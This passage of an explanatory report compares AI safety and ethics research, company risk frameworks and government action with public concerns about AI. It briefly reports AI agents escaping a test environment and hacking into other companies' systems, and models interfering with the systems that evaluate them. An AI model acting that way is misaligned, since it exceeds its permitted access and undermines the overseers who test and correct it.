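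Conference coverage of misuse is harder to judge. More Americans say they worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, and conferences publish a good deal of relevant research. Red-teaming papers often test whether someone could trick a model into helping with a crime, and Silva and Oduro counted another 124 papers on safeguards. But most of this research is about the model, and hardly any is about what criminals do. Fewer than 1% of the safety papers used evidence from AI systems already in use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's labels show a similar pattern, with 82 for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) on the safety side, compared with 40 for cyberattacks and 6 for malicious deepfakes.

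The number of conference papers about human control depends on how broadly one defines the term. In Silva and Oduro's data, 16 papers are mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI or about scheming. The total rises to 150 if one includes research on monitoring models, on supervising AI whose work is too difficult for people to check, and on models deliberately built to misbehave for study. Adding alignment training brings it to 548, still only 0.8% of all accepted papers. About 8 in 10 Americans say it is very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most of them probably mean something broader than any of these research topics.

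There is a similar mismatch for some minority groups. Black people in Britain are especially worried about facial recognition in policing, but only 27 papers were mainly about surveillance or policing. Silva and Oduro were interested in harm to Black people, but just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none names Black communities. This is partly because Silva and Oduro's definition places most research on social bias under ethics. But even among the ethics papers, only 77 of 4,226 name Black communities, though human checks suggested the true number is somewhat higher.

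These counts cover what AI researchers publish at their field's leading conferences. Economists who study AI and employment publish mainly in economics journals, and experts on cybercrime have their own conferences, so a low count here does not mean that scholars neglect a subject.

### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 venues between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network linking coauthors and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

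In this network, 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. If authors had chosen their partners at random, the figure would have been about half. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two communities are highly insular.

The 83.1% probably exaggerates the split, because Roytburg and Miller classify authors by their papers. When two people write a safety paper together, both count more as safety authors, so working together itself makes them look alike. Roytburg and Miller also describe the authors behind this figure as working exclusively in one field. This can't be true of all of them, since someone who has written only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. Presumably they assigned people with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network, to one side or the other.

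The researchers also measured separation by checking whether a chain of co-authors connects two people. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are connected. The figure was 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so there is some distance between the communities. But ethics authors also seem to be poorly connected to each other. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author.

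The 1% of researchers with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two communities. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that contact between the communities depends on a few people. But the figure is still 52.9% when the community labels are shuffled, so most of the effect comes from a few very active researchers linking everyone in the network. Removing the 200 best-connected authors would still separate the communities further, raising the share of links within each community from 83.1% to 89.7%.

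Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how directly each paper addresses the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also includes papers that have no reason to discuss them, such as a technical study of whether a ranking is fair.

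Only 163 papers went further in addressing the concerns of both ethics and safety. Of these, 72 covered the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field. Attacks were more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers. Some ethics papers argued, for example, that fears of losing control of AI depend on it working much better than it does. The public quarrel that followed the Statement on AI Risk rarely appears in the research literature, where only 32 of more than 3,500 papers attacked the other field.

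When AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't discuss each other's work, there can be practical consequences. Silva and Oduro describe several papers which found that filters for toxic language and some kinds of alignment training harm people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Safety measures caused this harm, but the researchers presented it as an ethics problem, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss it.

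### Do the topics show what authors think matters?

Paper counts may be a poor measure of researchers' priorities, because conferences reward results that reviewers can check, and running a program on a benchmark can't show whether AI will cause mass unemployment. In Silva and Oduro's data, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and only 1% included studies with people. For ethics papers, the figures were 69% and 11%.

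Surveys of researchers support the objection. In University College London's survey, 7.1% of AI researchers were most worried about jobs, yet fewer than 0.1% of conference papers are mainly about labour. Researchers evidently worry about some things that they rarely study, at least for these conferences.

NeurIPS provided a partial test in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The statements did not count towards the page limit, and authors could mention a danger without an experiment or proof. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 of them. The average length was 169 words, and about 10% of authors in effect declined, some by writing only "Not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed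 misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Overall, authors used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Of these, 24% discussed bias or fairness, 19% privacy, 10% the environment, 6% work and employment, and 6% effects on the media, mainly misinformation. The researchers drew their categories from the statements, and none of the 11 kinds of impact they list is loss of control or extinction.

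Authors brought up work far more often when they did not need a result about it, which fits the objection. However, a mention is much easier to write than a paper, and some of these authors were writing about higher productivity. Bias and privacy also still came up much more often than jobs, so the difficulty of studying jobs can't be the only reason few papers are about them.

The test has weaknesses. Authors had to discuss the effects of their own paper, which may have little to do with what they fear from AI in general, for example if the paper presents a faster algorithm. The statements also predate ChatGPT by two years. Many authors also made little effort. According to Ashurst and colleagues, an earlier survey found that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. NeurIPS said in its guidance that it would not reject a paper because of the statement alone, so authors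 had little reason to do more.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist that includes a question about whether the paper discusses potential negative effects on society. Authors could now put that discussion anywhere in the paper, and it counted towards the page limit. These changes make it much harder to repeat the comparison for papers written since language models came into wide use.

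## What do AI companies' ethics and safety teams say about risk?

AI companies write about risk in research papers, safety frameworks and reports on their own models. These official texts mostly cover how models behave and a few possible catastrophes. They cover jobs, misinformation and the loss of human skills much less. Some employees and executives sound more alarmed when they speak for themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment (behaviour that goes against what people intend) as low. A month later the head of its alignment research said the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was above 10%.

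### Ethics teams and their limits

Responsible-AI teams check a company's products for bias, privacy problems and other harms to users. They write internal principles, test systems before launch and advise engineers, but product managers and executives usually decide what to release. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people who did this work in Silicon Valley. They found that these "ethics owners" had to fit ethics to the industry's beliefs, including faith in technical fixes and the idea that a company can only do what the market allows. People in that position can propose a fairer version of a product much more easily than they can argue against selling it.

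*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, describes similar problems. Ethics staff struggled for attention at companies organised around product launches, and had few numbers to show at companies that reward measurable results. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they relied on. Raising a problem could also damage their careers, particularly if they came from marginalised groups. Both studies rely on what ethics staff said about their employers, and product managers might describe the same events differently.

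Several companies have since broken up such teams. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. (She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.) Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta split up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. OpenAI has also dissolved two safety teams. It closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, in May 2024, and its small mission alignment team in February 2026. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, since the members often move to product groups. They may have more influence over a launch there, but probably less freedom to publish criticism.

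### What company researchers study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. They searched a research database for work from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model" or "GPT", and added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. This produced 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

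Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Much of the companies' work was on aligning and testing models, mostly before release.

The team then searched all the generative AI papers for words related to eight areas where deployed AI could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Sixty-seven of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) matched. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these harms, but university papers covered them only slightly more often.

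Companies wrote about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and coding errors in 1.6% of their papers, compared with 0.8% for universities. Excluding those two topics, the totals are about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. Universities wrote 53 papers on misinformation, and companies wrote 8. Only six company papers dealt with topics such as persuasion or flattery by chatbots. Neither group wrote any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although many Americans fear that AI will weaken human connection.

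Many of the matching papers were probably not about harm, since only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were also safety papers. Employment was not one of the eight areas. Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote 88% of the company papers, so the 4% mostly reflects their work. Anthropic and OpenAI together wrote 8%.

Strauss and colleagues also write that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". Their data show that companies publish little of this research and universities publish much more, but not that nobody at the companies works on it. Their chart omits any category where an institution has fewer than ten papers, so an institution with no bar may still have published some. Each safety paper counts in only one category, and a company study that tests a model for bias could easily be counted under testing. The team also excluded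 system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's abilities and test results, which is where they describe many of their own tests for bias.

### How safety frameworks define risk

A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing the most dangerous capabilities its models might develop. The company names a capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, and sets a threshold for it. Staff test new models, and if one crosses the threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back.

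The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI chose these capabilities using five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without the AI, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

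These criteria exclude most of what the public worries about. Mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably build up over years, and governments could respond. Biased decisions existed long before AI, and one unfair loan refusal is far below the severity threshold, even if millions of refusals together do a lot of harm.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk that MIT researchers drew up from the literature. In the framework, OpenAI planned to test for some of the risks in three categories and to research three other categories, but made no plans for the remaining 18.

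| Public worry | Closest MIT category | OpenAI's plans in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Inequality and decline in employment quality | None |
| Loss of human skills | Overreliance and unsafe use | None |
| Inaccurate information | False or misleading information | None |
| Biased decisions | Unfair discrimination | None |
| Fraud | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | None |
| Hacking and weapons | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Tests for some of these risks |
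| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals | Research, without systematic tests |

Companies address some of these risks outside their frameworks. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias and hallucinations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a May 2025 interview that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. But OpenAI has not committed in its framework to act at any level of unemployment.

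### What a framework commits a company to

Coggins and colleagues used affordance theory to separate what OpenAI claims from what it has bound itself to do. The theory describes what an object lets people do and how strongly it pushes them to do it. The researchers sorted passages of the framework by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but cannot require them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members, decides its resources, and can reject its advice or make decisions without consulting it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities, but it must announce this publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase, and stay more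 protective than the rival.

The analysis is a useful guide to who decides, but its method partly determines its verdict. The researchers point out that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything. They also say that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities, on the grounds that the new version drops that label. Dropping the label allows such releases, which is weaker than encouraging them. They describe chief executive Sam Altman as a leader of the board's safety committee, based on a May 2024 announcement, but he had left the committee that September, so it was more independent of him than they suggest.

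Other reviewers have also found the frameworks weak. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored several companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Its head, Siméon Campos, said that writing plans down had been a big step but that many were still far from adequate. Anthropic has since loosened its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the third version, the company dropped its promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. He thinks the most important promises are the regular public risk reports and the requirement that senior leaders and the board approve big advances in capability.

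### "Low" risk and a 10% chance

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from models the company already had. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that they are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited problems. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

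Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from its previous rating of "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also describes Anthropic's disclosure that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the automated filters that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the misalignment chapter in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, though it suggested some minor changes. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate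 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A second team had much better access, including staff interviews and eleven weeks of internal data, as Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for such acceleration, citing what it expected from future models.

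Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on 9 September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was a personal estimate and that he later called the risk from current models low.

Anthropic's rating and Hubinger's estimate are compatible because the rating covers Anthropic's own models as they stood in July 2026, while the estimate covers any AI that anyone builds in the next ten years, including superintelligence. Hubinger said Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment" for superintelligence.

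Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance that AI kills everyone is 0.01% this year and doubles every year. Over ten years the total is about 10%, with more than half of it in the last year. After five years the total is only 0.3%, so a company could truthfully describe the risk from its current models as low in one report after another. METR's reasoning has a similar implication. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, a low rating today offers little reassurance about much stronger models.

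Hubinger's use of "we" to describe his colleagues' views is harder to assess than the percentage he gives. He knows them but did not survey them, and nobody has published an anonymous poll of Anthropic's staff.

### A resignation and calls to slow down

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had announced his resignation on 8 September. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they thought no one else would act responsibly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes both men's posts.

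Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headline phrase "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure, not fake, and argued that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually do so. He wanted AI companies to coordinate, and thought they might need to temporarily stop improving their models.

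Before he left, senior people had begun asking for a way to slow AI development. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and reports that both companies officially endorsed the letter. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder points out that it calls for the ability to slow development if necessary, not for a pause.

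Altman told reporters that week that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development and that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pachocki went further in a 6 September essay, "An Alien Mind", writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) links these fears to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its new model development as a result.

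Anthropic largely agreed with the September warnings and said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic also brought in METR to investigate four incidents in which its models hacked into other organisations' systems.

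By the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies and most of the American public broadly agreed that AI development should slow down, but they may not want the same kind of slowdown. Amodei and Altman want one that applies to the whole industry, and neither has offered to stop alone. Pollsters have mostly asked about slowing AI in general, without specifying who would have to go first.

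### Candour or marketing?

Some commentators doubt the warnings. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) calls the concerns "manufactured". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a theory that companies want a slowdown so they can stop spending so heavily on a race nobody can win. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei, about AI systems as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", partly as an attempt to position his company. Warning that a product could end the world also implies that it is powerful, which could appeal to investors.

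Coxon wrote of the warnings, "This is not a marketing stunt," and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him saying that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear privately. If the warnings were only marketing, staff should be calmer in private than in public. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any stock, so he had no shares to promote. He is one witness and did not name the people he had heard, but his account agrees with Hubinger's post. A company looking for publicity would also be unlikely to announce that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence.

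In documents filed in October for its stock market listing, Anthropic also disclosed to investors that its models had tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate them and that its monitoring does not cover every use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Investors can sue a company that hides serious risks, which is reason enough to disclose them, so these disclosures are better evidence of what has happened than of what anyone at Anthropic fears.

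The companies' actions are harder to interpret than their statements. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, in the same months that Amodei was calling for a slowdown. That could be hypocrisy, but a company might act the same way if it sincerely feared the race and believed dropping out would achieve nothing.

Amodei and one of his critics, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, argued over this evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Calvin's list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei answered by citing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He acknowledged that people could find an ulterior motive for each.

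Calvin's list also includes a case in which Anthropic played down a danger. After its models hacked into outside systems, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter. A configuration error really had left the models connected to the internet during tests, but by explaining the incidents this way, Anthropic also put the blame on the test set-up instead of its product. There is fairly strong evidence that many people at these companies sincerely fear future AI, but the companies' official accounts of harm their own products have already done deserve more suspicion.

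## Which risks do governments and legislators talk about?

American and British officials have publicly accepted that people could lose control of advanced AI. Both national governments have responded mainly with research, testing and voluntary promises, while most of the public wants compulsory rules. Three American states have passed binding laws. Governments no longer warn of catastrophe in the joint statements they issue at AI summits. Members of parliament increasingly connect AI with jobs, but they propose promoting AI far more often than restricting it.

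### Four summits

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023 and issued a joint statement after each. None of the statements is binding.

| Summit | Catastrophic risks named | Other harms named | Growth and access | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and problems of control | Bias, loss of privacy, deceptive content | Benefits for all, "pro-innovation" rules | 28 countries and the EU |
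| Seoul, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades oversight | Energy use, unequal access | Two of the three main headings | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | Threats to reliable information, energy use | Open AI, smaller digital divides | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| Delhi, February 2026 | None | Demands on energy and natural resources | The main theme | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

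*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because AI does not follow human intent. It described the risks as especially concerning in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also called bias, privacy and deceptive content critically important issues. It did not mention job losses or extinction, although the Statement on AI Risk had drawn news coverage to extinction five months earlier.

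In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers said severe risks could come from AI that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or from AI that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

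The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris does not mention thresholds. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but used the word "risks" only once, about the integrity of information. They shifted attention from safety to jobs, another public worry, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on the job market. The United States and Britain refused to sign, as Business Standard (2025) reported.

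Both countries and China endorsed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in Delhi. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. The declaration is mostly about spreading AI widely and giving poorer countries access to it, and it offers workers only training. Dawn reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) links this change to much of the world's fear of being left out of AI. That is plausible, since more developing countries took part in the later summits. But every Bletchley signatory except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the Delhi declaration, so new participants can't be the whole explanation. Those governments warned of catastrophe in 2023 and accepted a text with no such warning in 2026. They may not have changed their minds, because a joint statement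 contains only what its signatories are willing to say together, and the host strongly influences its subject.

Two weeks before the summit, Britain released the second International AI Safety Report, by an international panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, who presented it in Delhi. According to Brookings, the panel reviewed the emerging risks of general-purpose AI and practical ways to manage them, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It also discussed "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises particular safeguards if its models reach a certain level of ability. The experts acknowledged that tests were immature and that there were gaps in the evidence. Scientists were thus still discussing the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, although the governments' joint statements no longer mentioned them.

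### Members of parliament on AI and work

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched in many languages for words about AI, automation and algorithms, and found 19,411 speeches that used them. A language model then picked out 5,317 that connected the technology with work, and recorded whether the speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what response they proposed. A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model about relevance for 97.8% of them.

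Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of them that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. The share of all speeches that dealt with both AI and work therefore roughly tripled, from about 0.19% to 0.57%. This increase accounts for about 60% of the growth in AI's share of speeches.

Hardly any Americans name technology as the country's main problem unprompted, so the 1.70% share gives no reason to think that AI comes up less readily in parliament than among the public. The comparison is rough, because the keyword search also catches speeches about older kinds of automation.

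Legislators differ more clearly from the public in what they want to do. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were about promoting or investing in AI, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training, and 2.3% about compensating people who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg correctly expected regulation to be more common than compensation. They point out that much earlier research on automation assumed politicians would argue mainly about how to compensate those who lose out.

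The parties disagreed about whether AI is good for workers. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right speakers described an opportunity in 80–86% of such speeches and a threat in about a third (one speech could describe both). Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but proposed promoting AI more often than restricting it. Members of governing parties were more positive than the opposition, even after the researchers controlled for party type, country and year.

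The optimism of radical right parties is surprising because earlier studies found that workers whose jobs are vulnerable to automation are more likely to support these parties. American legislators were also among the most positive, although most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The study doesn't measure how often legislators discuss catastrophe. About two-thirds of the AI speeches in 2026 were not about work, and Chueri and Törnberg did not sort those speeches by subject. Their data also end five months before the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed what legislators talk about.

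### Committees in the American states

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. Benefits scored higher overall. For government services, the reports received 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. None of the reports mentioned any risk for agriculture.

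The team also compared the risks in the reports with those in 65 documents that MIT researchers had used for their list of AI risks.

| Risk | Share of the research documents | Share of the state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Inequality and decline in employment quality | 41% | 44% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
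| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

With only 18 reports, each accounts for nearly six percentage points, so small differences mean little. The comparison also favors the research documents, because MIT selected them for listing AI risks, while the committees had many other things to cover. Neither problem can explain why none of the reports discussed AI that pursues its own goals, when nearly half of the research documents did.

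The committees covered many of Americans' concerns about misinformation, bias and employment. They paid more attention to employment than the AI conferences do. But they said almost nothing about human control of AI, which Americans now want the government to protect. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, when fewer people were discussing this issue.

Migineishvili and colleagues also object that the reports treat risks in isolation. A committee might recommend testing a biased model, for instance, without asking whether the bias comes from old inequalities in policing or housing that better software can't remove. Many recommendations were vague. The researchers say Alaska's committee proposed legal protection against the "misuse of AI" without further detail, but Alaska is not in their own list of states with committees, and they seem to have confused it with Arkansas.

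### African governments

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches and other public statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. Every strategy presented AI mainly as a means of development. Nigeria, for example, links it to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy.

When these governments discussed risks, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job disruption. They paid little attention to highly capable AI, the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, or dependence on foreign technology. Kenya was a partial exception because its strategy covers the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism".

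Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to safety, but their own ratings of the 13 national strategies are more mixed. They rated six low on safety, five medium or medium-high, and two, those of Nigeria and Morocco, high. Politicians' speeches tended to score lower than the written strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high and its speeches low, and speeches also scored lower in Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, so another reader might have rated the texts somewhat differently.

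Official optimism in these countries may match public opinion. Nigerians are mostly hopeful about AI, and Nigerians and Kenyans are less likely than most to expect job losses. But the ratings measure how much governments say about safety, and no survey has asked Africans whether they think their governments say enough.

### Washington's race with China

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Delhi summit that the United States rejects global governance of AI, although he said some regulation at home was necessary.

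Most Americans rank the goals differently. In AP-NORC's poll that month, far more adults gave a high rating to human control and worker protection than to competition with China. The Los Angeles Times reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly, but that most people in both parties wanted human control and protection for workers. In the poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue.

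Nearly half of the Americans surveyed rated competition with China as very important, though they could give every goal that rating. But when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, a large majority put safe development first.

The administration does not deny that AI could get out of control. On 29 September, the day after AP-NORC finished interviewing, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies agreed to monitor whether their models are aligned, to guard against cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop models from hacking into other systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of oversight:

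- controls on the models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The public could learn more from outside audits than from a company's own report, if the auditors publish what they find. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. By contrast, most Americans want independent safety standards to be compulsory.

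### Binding laws in three states

States have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI, but Congress rejected it (Migineishvili et al.). That September, California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to developers of the most powerful models. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

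Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These duties are binding but mainly involve disclosure and checking. Under the California act, a company largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

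California and Illinois are among the 18 states whose committee reports did not discuss AI pursuing its own goals. Within two years of California's 2023 report, the state's legislators had passed a law that addresses loss of control, so a committee report can be a poor guide to what a state will do later.

Some members of Congress want stronger measures. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed outlawing superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres. None of these had become law by early December 2026. A ban would go further than most Americans want when a milder option is available.

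### What British ministers told the Lords

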